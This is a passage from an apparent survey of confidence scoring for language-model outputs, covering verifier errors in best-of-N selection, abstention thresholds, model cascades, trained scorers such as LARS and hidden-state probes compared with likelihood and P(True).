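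*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured this kind of loss by adding errors to a perfect grader. For each GSM8K question, the grader chose from 32 answers generated by a model with about a billion parameters. Without errors, it found a right answer for 77.2% of the questions, the best possible result. Reversing 10% of its verdicts at random cut accuracy to 53.1%, and reversing 30% cut it to 28.7%. With half of the verdicts reversed, accuracy was 21.1%, the same as without selection. A grader that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, even though format has a weak correlation with correctness.

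Random errors make accuracy level off, but accuracy falls only if wrong answers dominate the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection by comparing the upper ends of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. Accuracy can keep rising with $N$ or eventually fall, depending on which distribution has more of the extreme scores.

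Suppose right answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is then 0.67, but a wrong answer is about 200 times as likely as a right one to score above 5. If half of the candidates are right, choosing the highest-scoring one from a short list is better than choosing at random, but the highest-scoring one on a very long list is almost certainly wrong. AUROC can't predict this reversal because it gives every pair of right and wrong answers equal weight.

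*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a learned verifier to choose among generated programs. As the number of candidates grew to 2,048, the verifier's score for its chosen program kept rising, but the program's actual quality, measured by running it, peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. When programs were chosen by running them instead, quality kept improving and reached 0.831.

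An accepted answer is most likely to be wrong when the question is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers questions for which the system has to draw many samples before one passes the verifier. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and half of all samples pass, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only one sample in 64 passes, about 64% of them are wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers also found more false positives among questions that had needed more samples. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

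Likelihood fails in a similar way. Kang and colleagues found that average log-probability stopped helping beyond 16 samples, and the empty translations described earlier are the extreme case. In the same study, choosing the answer whose samples had the highest average self-certainty, an untrained score, gave 46.9% on MATH with eight samples but only 32.9% with 64. The average for a common answer stays near the middle, while an answer that appears only once can keep an extreme score, and larger sets of samples contain more of these one-off answers.

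One option is to stop sampling before accuracy declines. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* derives a warning sign that can be computed from the scores alone, without knowing the correct answers. The sign is designed for scorers that separate right and wrong answers into two groups, and its reliability is less clear when wrong answers score higher on average.

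Combining several verifiers can also help, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) proposes. It adds that precision matters more than recall as lists of candidates grow, because missing some right answers is tolerable but accepting wrong ones is not. Asking the same verifier repeatedly is less useful because its verdicts on one candidate aren't independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine verdicts will accept it 73% of the time.

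Using information from the rest of the list also offers some protection, because an isolated wrong answer with an extreme score has less influence when the method also counts how many candidates agree with it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on OlympiadBench, the single-answer verifier's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 46.3% when the list grew from 16 to 64 candidates. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 52.1% with weighted voting on the same scores, and from 51.5% to 53.7% with the whole-list verifier, which was trained separately for each list size.

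The most direct remedy is to train the scorer on the mistakes it selects. In each round of an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the system sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that the scorer rated highest, and added the results to the scorer's training data. The quality of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with this retraining and fell to 0.125 without it. This method requires a reliable way to check at least some of the answers. If it is practical to check every candidate, as it is for many programs, the system can choose using the check alone.

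## Deciding when to withhold an answer

A system that has chosen its best candidate can still decline to show it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes training the model to say "I don't know" from leaving the model unchanged and comparing a confidence score with a threshold. With a threshold, an operator can change how many questions the system answers without retraining anything. Thresholds also make it easy to compare two confidence scores, either by setting them to give the same coverage and counting the errors, or by setting them to give the same accuracy and counting the answers.

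### RePAQ and FiD at the same coverage

Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of reranker scores and sequence likelihood in *PAQ*. They generated 65 million question–answer pairs from Wikipedia and built RePAQ, which answers a new question by finding a similar stored question and returning its answer. A reranker takes the new question together with each of 50 stored pairs and scores the match. They compared RePAQ with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which retrieves Wikipedia passages and generates an answer from them. On Natural Questions, RePAQ withheld an answer when its reranker score fell below a threshold, and FiD withheld one when the answer's log-probability fell below a threshold.

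When each system answered 75% of the questions, RePAQ was right on 59% of its answers and FiD on 55%. When each answered 50%, RePAQ led by more than 10 points. FiD was more accurate only when the systems answered more than 85% of the questions.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the two systems also give different answers. Comparing each system's gain with the largest gain its own answers allow partly corrects for that. When they answer every question, RePAQ is right about 48% of the time and FiD about 51%. At 75% coverage, a perfect ranking would raise these figures to about 64% and 69%. RePAQ's score achieved roughly 70% of the possible gain, and FiD's log-probability only about 20%.

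Even so, RePAQ's mistakes may simply be easier to spot. In 32% of cases, none of the 50 retrieved question-answer pairs had the right answer, and in those cases the retrieved questions were much less similar to the question asked. FiD's mistakes don't necessarily come with such an obvious sign.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is a fairer test because it keeps FiD's answers fixed and changes only the score. A classifier trained on FiD's log-probability, loss and passage-retrieval scores did better than log-probability alone, especially at low coverage. RePAQ's score worked best for FiD's answers, even though RePAQ had scored its own answer rather than FiD's.

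This may be because Lewis and colleagues kept a generated question in their collection only if a smaller version of FiD gave the expected answer to it. A close match in the collection therefore means that a similar model has already given the expected answer to nearly the same question. RePAQ's score could thus indicate which questions are easy for FiD without measuring anything about the particular answer.

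The result also bears on the doubts about listwise training. Like NSEdit's rerankers, this one was trained only to prefer right candidates over wrong ones for the same question, and only on lists that contained a right answer, yet its scores ranked questions well.

### Passing a question to a larger model

A system can pass a question to a slower and more accurate model instead of withholding a doubtful answer. Lewis and colleagues let RePAQ answer first and sent the question to FiD if RePAQ's score fell below a threshold chosen on validation data. On Natural Questions, RePAQ answered 57% of the questions, and the combined system was 2.1 times as fast as FiD alone and slightly more accurate (52.3% against 51.4%). With a lower threshold, RePAQ answered 80% of the questions, and the system matched FiD's accuracy at 4.6 times its speed.

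The benefit depends on how the two models compare. On TriviaQA, where RePAQ alone scored 52.1% and FiD 67.6%, the combination scored 67.3% and had to use FiD more often. In the Korean deployment test described earlier, combining models could offer almost no benefit.

A threshold on the first model's score is also a crude rule, because it ignores whether the second model would do any better. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that the small and large models are right, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the large one, measured in the same units as a right answer. Passing the question on pays only if

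$$p_2 - p_1 > c.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the small model has a 40% chance of being right on each of two questions. If the large model's chances are 90% and 45%, only the first question is worth passing on, but a threshold on $p_1$ would pass on both or neither. A learned rule could estimate the difference between the two models' chances from examples that both have answered. It would need labels for both models, and a new version of either could make it out of date.

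### Two scores for the same answers

In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) scored the answers of one system at a time. For a small T5 model that answered Natural Questions from memory, they trained two classifiers to predict whether each answer was right. One used only the sequence likelihood, while the other also used the average of T5's final hidden states for the question. Both were trained on the same labels, so a difference between them can't come from extra labels, as it could in the NSEdit comparison.

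The second classifier raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.929, but coverage at 80% accuracy rose only from 10.4% to 11.3%, or about 30 more of the 3,610 test questions. T5 was right on 25.5% of the questions, so a perfect ranking would have allowed 32% coverage. Coverage at a strict accuracy requirement depends on the few wrong answers that score highest, so a large gain in AUROC can bring only a small gain in coverage.

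For DPR, a system that extracts answers from retrieved passages, the baseline classifier used the model's normalized passage and answer scores. Adding hidden states raised the share of questions DPR could answer at 80% accuracy from 28.9% to 30.5%. When Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier to choose among DPR's 1,000 candidate answers to each question, accuracy rose only from 41.2% to 41.4%. Information about the question can help identify which questions a system gets wrong, but it can't help choose among candidate answers because it is the same for all of them.

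More recent models show larger differences. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared length-normalized likelihood with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states from just before the answer begins. The table averages the results for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Excess area is the area between a score's risk–coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking, so lower is better.

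| Questions | Likelihood AUROC | Probe AUROC | Likelihood excess area | Probe excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.646 | 0.801 | 0.217 | 0.103 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.662 | 0.721 | 0.245 | 0.186 |
| MedicalQA | 0.622 | 0.659 | 0.260 | 0.236 |

Likelihood had a higher AUROC than the probe in two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. It scored 0.783 to the probe's 0.750 for Ministral 8B on TriviaQA, and 0.690 to 0.642 for Llama 3.2 3B on MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so neither lead is much larger than the sampling error.

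Adding likelihood to the probe raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average. This probably understates what likelihood can add, because the researchers fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe. The probe's predictions look better on those questions than on new ones, so the fit gives the probe too much weight.

The study also set target error rates between 5% and 30%, chose a threshold for each on separate questions, and measured the actual error on the test questions. On TriviaQA, the actual error differed from the target by an average of 19 percentage points with likelihood and 6 with the probe. For Ministral on BioASQ, likelihood and the other measures based on the model's output distribution could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. If 10 of the 50 highest-scoring answers are wrong and spread evenly among the right ones, no threshold within that group will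 bring the error much below 20%. On MedicalQA, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, neither score came close to the target error rates.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained selector with a baseline filter at nearly the same coverage, although the baseline uses P(True), not likelihood. Qwen3-14B generated one answer to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The baseline filter asks the same model whether the answer is correct and recalibrates the result on 500 labeled answers. The trained selector is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 labeled examples to judge answers.

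At a threshold of 0.65, the filter showed 40.2% of the answers with an error rate of 23.0%, and the selector showed 40.9% with an error rate of 16.2%. Out of every 1,000 questions, the filter would show 92 wrong answers and the selector 66. The paper's main figures show a larger difference, with coverage rising from 20.2% to 30.9% and the error rate falling from 23.0% to 14.5%, but they include a threshold of 0.85, at which the filter showed only two of the 2,000 answers.

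The researchers also used the selector's 8,000 labels to fit a logistic regression to the original P(True) score. This didn't help, because the regression could only rescale the score and left the order of the answers unchanged. The labels helped the selector because it could learn new features of the question and answer. Training Qwen itself to abstain by reinforcement learning gave mixed results. Terven and colleagues tried three changes to the training method, and each helped in some runs and hurt in others.

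### LARS reads the words and their probabilities

The scorers described so far use the generator's probabilities or a representation of the question and answer, or at most combine summaries of the two. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) give a single network each word together with its probability. Their scorer, LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), is a version of the text model RoBERTa. It has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the generators it scores.

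The same probability can mean different things for different words. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B was about equally accurate on questions about dates and about people, but it gave higher probabilities to the tokens of dates. Ranking answers by likelihood would therefore place those with dates too high. A word such as "might" can also have a high probability while expressing doubt about the name that follows.

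The input contains the question, then the answer one token at a time, with each token followed by its probability. RoBERTa represents every token as a vector of $d = 768$ numbers, so LARS has to turn each probability into a vector of the same size. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ intervals. If the probability falls in interval $r$, LARS sets the entries from $(r-1)d/k$ to $rd/k$ to one and the rest to zero, then rescales the vector. With eight intervals, each would have its own block of 96 entries.

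The interval boundaries are quantiles of the probabilities in the training data, so each interval holds about the same number of tokens. If most probabilities are close to 1, the intervals there are narrow, and the network can distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS with binary cross-entropy on up to six answers per question, which GPT-3.5 had labeled right or wrong.

On TriviaQA, length-normalized likelihood had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75 across five generators, and LARS had 0.82 to 0.87. On GSM8K, a version of LARS trained on mathematics raised AUROC from a range of 0.56 to 0.69 to a range of 0.71 to 0.84. The real advantage over likelihood may be somewhat smaller, because the paper does not compare LARS with the plain product of the probabilities, which ranked questions better than the normalized form in Aichberger and colleagues' tests.

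The researchers trained one version without probabilities and another without text to see which part of the input mattered. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. Higher is better for both measures.

| Score | AUROC | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Trained on probabilities only | 0.721 | 0.372 |
| Trained on text only | 0.750 | 0.581 |
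| LARS, trained on both | 0.851 | 0.760 |

Removing the probabilities from the scorer's input lowered AUROC by 0.10, and removing the text lowered it by 0.13. The probabilities and the text therefore each give the scorer useful information that the other lacks. Training a scorer on the probabilities alone was not clearly better than averaging their logarithms. It gave a slightly higher AUROC but a lower rejection ratio. This scorer was a small network with two hidden layers, so a better design might have extracted more information from the probabilities.

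### Training on beam-search scores alone

Speech recognition provides a more thorough test of how much training can extract from the generator's own scores. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) trains an estimator of confidence in the tokens and words of a transcript that a speech recognizer has produced by beam search. The estimator receives no text, audio or hidden states.

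The usual measure of confidence in a token is its probability at the step where it was added. But beam search picks tokens based on the transcript's total score, so a correct token may have ranked only second or third at its step. A token at rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, because $r-1$ other tokens are at least as probable. A correct second-ranked token therefore never gets a confidence above 0.5, however well it fits the rest of the sentence.

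For each token, the estimator receives eight numbers:

- the token's score and its rank;
- the summed scores of the tokens before it and of those after it;
- the four highest scores at that step.

The inputs pass through one hidden layer of 64 units to give a confidence between 0 and 1. The network has only about 600 parameters. A separate version for words uses five inputs and leaves out the four highest scores. Jia and Van hamme trained both on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with words and tokens labelled as correct or incorrect.

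| Test on LibriSpeech | ECE, usual confidence | ECE, trained | AUROC, usual confidence | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.75% | 0.30% | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| Words | 1.67% | 0.35% | 0.931 | 0.899 |

Training made the scores far better calibrated but hardly improved the ranking of tokens and worsened the ranking of words. The word estimator had less information. Its baseline averages the token probabilities, while the estimator uses the summed score of a word's tokens, their number and the worst rank among them, but not the scores of the competing tokens. Removing the four highest scores from the token estimator's inputs lowered its AUROC from 0.923 to 0.898, below that of the usual confidence. No other feature mattered nearly as much.

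Much of the useful information is therefore in how strong the alternatives were. This fits the earlier point that NSEdit's rerankers might only supply information already contained in the other four likelihoods. Results differed between recognizer architectures. Training left the AUROC for words unchanged at 0.93 with one and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.77 with another.

The experiment doesn't score whole transcripts, so it doesn't test sequence likelihood directly. Its results and those of the probability-only version of LARS suggest that labels help calibration more readily than ranking when the scorer uses only the generator's scores. Ranking improved more when scorers could also use the text or the hidden states, but two speech estimators that used the recognizer's hidden states ranked LibriSpeech tokens worse than the usual confidence did.

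### New topics, generators and answer formats

A trained scorer may learn what mistakes look like on one kind of question and then fail on another. This is the main objection to using one for abstention, since a deployed system will receive questions that are not in the scorer's training data. Sequence likelihood isn't trained on labels, so it can't overfit to them, but how well it predicts correctness also varies from task to task.

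Some trained scorers kept their advantage on new topics. Zhang and colleagues tested calibrators on questions about a given passage, using the model's own score for its top answer as the baseline. The best calibrator, trained on two datasets, let the model answer 60.7% of new questions from those datasets at 80% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for the baseline. On four other datasets, the figures were 57.6% and 45.9%.

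The newer calibrator's advantage over an older one, which relied mainly on the model's probabilities, shrank when the mistakes were of a kind it had not seen in training. In one test, each passage had an extra sentence that resembled the question and misled the model. After training on such passages, the newer calibrator reached 37.3% coverage at 80% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for the older one. When both had trained on ordinary passages instead, the figures were 27.5% and 24.7%.

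LARS also transfers better to new questions than to a new answer format. After training on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, it beat length-normalized likelihood on WebQA, another set of short factual questions, by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC for all five generators. On GSM8K, where the answers are solutions to arithmetic problems, its average gain over likelihood was only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a version trained on that task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, likelihood scored 0.686 and the transferred scorer 0.684.

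Changing the model that generates the answers reduced performance less. Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on one model's answers and tested it on another's, using three models and questions from TriviaQA. AUROC fell by at most about 0.04 and stayed at 0.83 or higher, well above the AUROC of sequence likelihood.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) is less favorable to LARS. It tests models that answer questions about an image with the help of a retrieved Wikipedia passage. It compares the published version of LARS, a version retrained on 15,000 questions of this kind, and LeMUQ, an extension of LARS introduced in the paper. LeMUQ also uses the probability each answer token would have had without the image, without the passage, and without either. The untrained baseline, predictive entropy, averages the negative log-likelihoods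 of ten sampled answers.

The published LARS had an average AUROC of 0.73, slightly below predictive entropy at 0.75. Retraining raised it to 0.84. The table averages results over two generators, two datasets and three retrieval systems, and also gives results for cases where one of these differed between training and testing.

| Changed after training | Predictive entropy | Retrained LARS | LeMUQ |
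|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Retrieval system | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Generator | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Dataset | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On a new dataset, predictive entropy beat the retrained LARS in seven of twelve comparisons, and LeMUQ's lead over predictive entropy shrank from 0.13 to about 0.01. Both datasets contain questions about images that require encyclopedic knowledge, so a fairly modest change of dataset was enough to remove LARS's advantage. Predictive entropy takes ten samples per question, and the study reports no result for the likelihood of a single answer, which would take less compute. The models answered only about 14% of the questions correctly, so the pattern may differ for more capable ones.

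LeMUQ did better than the retrained LARS in every case when it was trained on LLaVA and tested on Qwen, but worse in every case when the two models were swapped. Binz and colleagues suggest that it had learned patterns specific to Qwen's probabilities. If a scorer uses more of the generator's probabilities, its performance may therefore drop more when the generator changes.

A score can also still rank answers well on a new dataset when its threshold no longer holds. Terven and colleagues took the selector and the P(True) filter, both calibrated on TriviaQA, and applied them to Natural Questions without adjustment. The selector still ranked answers better than the filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But the threshold of 0.65, which should let through only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right, let through many wrong ones. The selector showed 14.7% of the answers, and 45.7%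 of those were wrong. The filter showed 21.2%, and 63.2% of those were wrong.

Under the study's scoring rule with threshold $\tau$, a right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scores $-\tau$, and a withheld answer scores zero. On average, answering scores better than withholding only if the accuracy of the answers shown exceeds $\tau$. The selector and the filter both scored lower than a system that never answered. Exact matching caused some of the apparent errors. A review of 75 responses to Natural Questions found 19 that it had wrongly rejected. Correcting these reduced the selector's loss but did not make its score positive.

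In speech recognition, Jia and Van hamme applied estimators trained on audiobooks to Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The recognizer's word error rate was 45.8% on Common Voice, up from 4.6% on the audiobooks. As on the audiobooks, the usual confidence was better than the trained score at ranking correct words above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.792 against 0.778. The trained score was still better calibrated, but its ECE rose from 0.35% to 18.6%. Training on 20,000 Common Voice recordings reduced its ECE to 2.3% and raised its AUROC to 0.891, well above that of the usual confidence.

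New labels can therefore restore a trained scorer's advantage, and the number needed may be modest. After training on 1,000 labeled questions, LARS beat the best untrained way of combining token probabilities on TriviaQA. Even fewer labels may be enough if the scorer still ranks answers well but its scores are too high or too low overall, as with the selector on Natural Questions, because the labels only have to set a new threshold.

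## Where the extra information comes from

A trained scorer may beat sequence likelihood because it has facts that the generator lacks, because it learned from labels what the generator's mistakes look like, or because it uses information that the generator computes but the likelihood leaves out. In the last case, a user may be able to get that information without a second model. In the other two, someone has to supply outside knowledge or labels.

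Researchers tell these explanations apart by comparing scores with different access to the generator. Sequence likelihood and P(True) use only the generator's output probabilities. A probe uses its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. A separate model uses only the question and the answer. If a probe beats every score based on output probabilities, the generator computes useful information that is missing from those probabilities. If a separate model does as well as the probe, that performance doesn't require the hidden states.

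### Why reprocessing the likelihood adds nothing

Let $L$ be an answer's likelihood and $Y$ its correctness. For any function $f$,

$$I(Y; f(L)) \le I(Y; L),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has $L$ can calculate $f(L)$, so every prediction based on $f(L)$ is also available from $L$. The limit applies to temperature scaling, to Platt scaling and even to a large neural network, provided that $L$ is its only input. It doesn't apply to length normalization, which also uses the number of tokens.

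A function of the likelihood can still improve AUROC if it changes the order of the scores. Suppose three equally large groups of answers have high, medium and low likelihoods, and 30%, 80% and 50% of them are right, respectively. Ranking by likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.41. A function that puts the medium group first and the high group last gives 0.72. The likelihood already separated the groups, and the labels were needed only to choose their order. A higher AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a score contains information beyond the likelihood.

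P(True) and probes aren't subject to this limit because they also depend on the words of the question and the answer. But a fixed network computes its hidden states from those words, so strictly speaking the hidden states can't contain more information than the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) therefore defines information as what a limited observer, such as a linear classifier, can extract. By this definition, a generator's probabilities can provide information beyond that in the text, as they did for LARS.

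### When self-verification beats likelihood

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, had Google's PaLM-2 write four answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They used each score to pick one answer and then as the confidence in that answer. Picking by sequence likelihood gave a truthful answer 48.2% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.398, which is worse than guessing. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, a form of P(True), gave 59.1% and 0.738. Reversing the likelihood ranking would have raised its AUROC only to 0.602, so asking the model did more than correct the direction of the ranking.

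The wording of the check made a large difference. When the model was given all four answers as a multiple-choice list, the probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of only 0.532. Rating the same chosen answers with a separate yes-or-no question gave 0.738. The letter's probability depends on the other answers in the list, so it is hard to compare between questions. Listwise rerankers have the same weakness.

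Two later studies found that the advantage depends on the task and the model. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested written answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had models choose from listed options and divided each option's score by the total for all options. The table gives AUROCs. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MedMCQA medical entrance exam questions.

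| Model and test | Likelihood | Length-normalized likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2, TruthfulQA, written | 0.398 | 0.501 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3, TruthfulQA, written | 0.405 | 0.421 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA, written | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4.1, MedMCQA, written | 0.633 | 0.670 | 0.639 |
| Ministral 3B, MedMCQA, written | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.652 |
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge, options | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.886 |
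| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA, options | 0.742 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA, options | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.363 |

The scores in a row don't all rate the same answers. In Phalod's tests, P(True) and normalized likelihood rate the same set of answers, but plain likelihood rates the answers selected by plain likelihood. For the small model Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had the higher AUROC (0.759 against 0.693), but plain likelihood had the lower average risk (0.233 against 0.275), probably because the answers it selected were more accurate.

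P(True) helped most with written answers to TruthfulQA, where popular false answers can have high likelihoods. Those high likelihoods can't be the whole explanation, because plain likelihood had a higher AUROC than P(True) for all five of Phalod's models on the same questions with listed options. The model's ability also matters. On ARC-Challenge, moving from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 7-billion one raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.765 to 0.886 but didn't change the AUROC of normalized likelihood. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, P(True) was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.463. That model answered only 28% of the questions correctly, not much better than picking options at random, so it had little knowledge to check its answers against.

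Self-verification can also fail for capable models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on questions about tables. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.812. Small changes in the prompt can also matter. Rewording the check raised the AUROC for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. P(True) needs no training, but a user still needs labeled examples from the task to find out whether it beats the likelihood.

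### Hidden states and the Volvo B58

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold factual knowledge that their output probabilities don't show. The researchers used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples per question. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer wasn't among them, so the researchers added it.

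The study measured knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher, a form of within-question ranking. The scores based on output probabilities were plain likelihood, length-normalized likelihood and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe trained on a right and a wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions.

The probe ordered more pairs correctly than any of the output-based scores, for every model and type of question. P(True) was always the best of those scores, and the probe's average lead over it was 40% in relative terms. For example, if P(True) had ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% lead would mean 70% for the probe. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The probe's lead over likelihood was larger than its lead over P(True).

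One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows Gemma's scores for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
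| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Likelihood orders three of them correctly, because it ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them. Length normalization also puts "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo", which leaves two pairs in the correct order. P(True) orders five pairs correctly, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied, and the probe orders all eight correctly.

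The probe's scores are all below 0.5, so a system that accepted only answers rated more likely right than wrong would reject both correct ones. The probe learned from pairs of answers to the same question, and the study tests only how well it ranks such answers, not whether its scores could identify the questions Gemma gets wrong.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller than one would expect from the 40%. The table shows how often each method returned a correct answer from the model's own samples, averaged over the three models.

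| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Best possible selector | 44.3% |

Likelihood closed 29% of the gap between random and perfect choice, and the probe closed 34%. For Gemma, where the probe had its largest lead in pairwise ranking, it improved on likelihood by only half a percentage point. Selection depends only on the top-ranked answer, whereas the pairwise measure also counts how a score orders the added reference answers and answers that the model almost never gives. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. With reference answers added to the lists, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. The comparison of selection methods leaves out P(True),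 the strongest alternative to the probe.

The probe was also trained on labels, which the output-based scores did not use. A classifier trained on the same labels to combine the three output-based scores would have been a fairer comparison. The right answers in the training set were greedy outputs that matched the reference text exactly, whereas the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, so the probe may have learned partly to recognize the style of the reference answers. A classifier that saw only the text of each answer could test this.

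A probe may also pick up much of what the likelihood measures. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear model could recover much of a text's average log-probability from the hidden states, and that adding the log-probability to a probe for grammaticality helped little. Grammaticality is different from correctness, but Phillips and colleagues also found that adding likelihood to a probe for correct answers helped little.

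### A yes-or-no margin that nearly matches a probe

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of the knowledge such probes find is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3 models the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning.

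The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time and was therefore right exactly half the time. The researchers subtracted its logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES", logits being the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. This margin was positive for every conclusion, but it still tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, forced YES or NO | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
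|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

Moving the cutoff from zero to a value fitted on other arguments raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the margins back towards zero. For the two larger models, the probe outperformed the margin by only about 0.01.

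The margin equals $\log(p_{\text{YES}}/p_{\text{NO}})$, so it ranks conclusions exactly as P(True) would if calculated over the same two words. This makes it a form of self-verification rather than a sequence likelihood, which would be the probability of writing the conclusion after the premises. The study found that this form of self-verification can nearly match a probe, but it didn't test whether sequence likelihood can.

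The last hidden state determines the margin, and the margin determines the forced answer, so by the data-processing rule neither step can add information, only lose it. The smallest model lost most of the information in the final step, where the cutoff turned every margin into the same answer.

The margin was further behind the probe in a second task, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to check the final position of an ant after a few moves on a grid. The margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. When the prompt for the logic task asked for arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03, an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters for P(True), with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so another format might have reduced their probe's lead, particularly for Gemma.

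Some of the probe's success on the logic task didn't depend on logic. Many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves, so a probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe did need the premises, reaching 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them.

### What the visible answer gives away

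When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, the case for hidden states became much weaker. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels from keyword matching, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new logical structures, and the probe had 0.856. With more careful labels from two language-model judges, the classifier had 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under a strict standard of correctness, and 0.970 and 0.837 under a lenient one. Combining the visible features with the hidden states didn't help.

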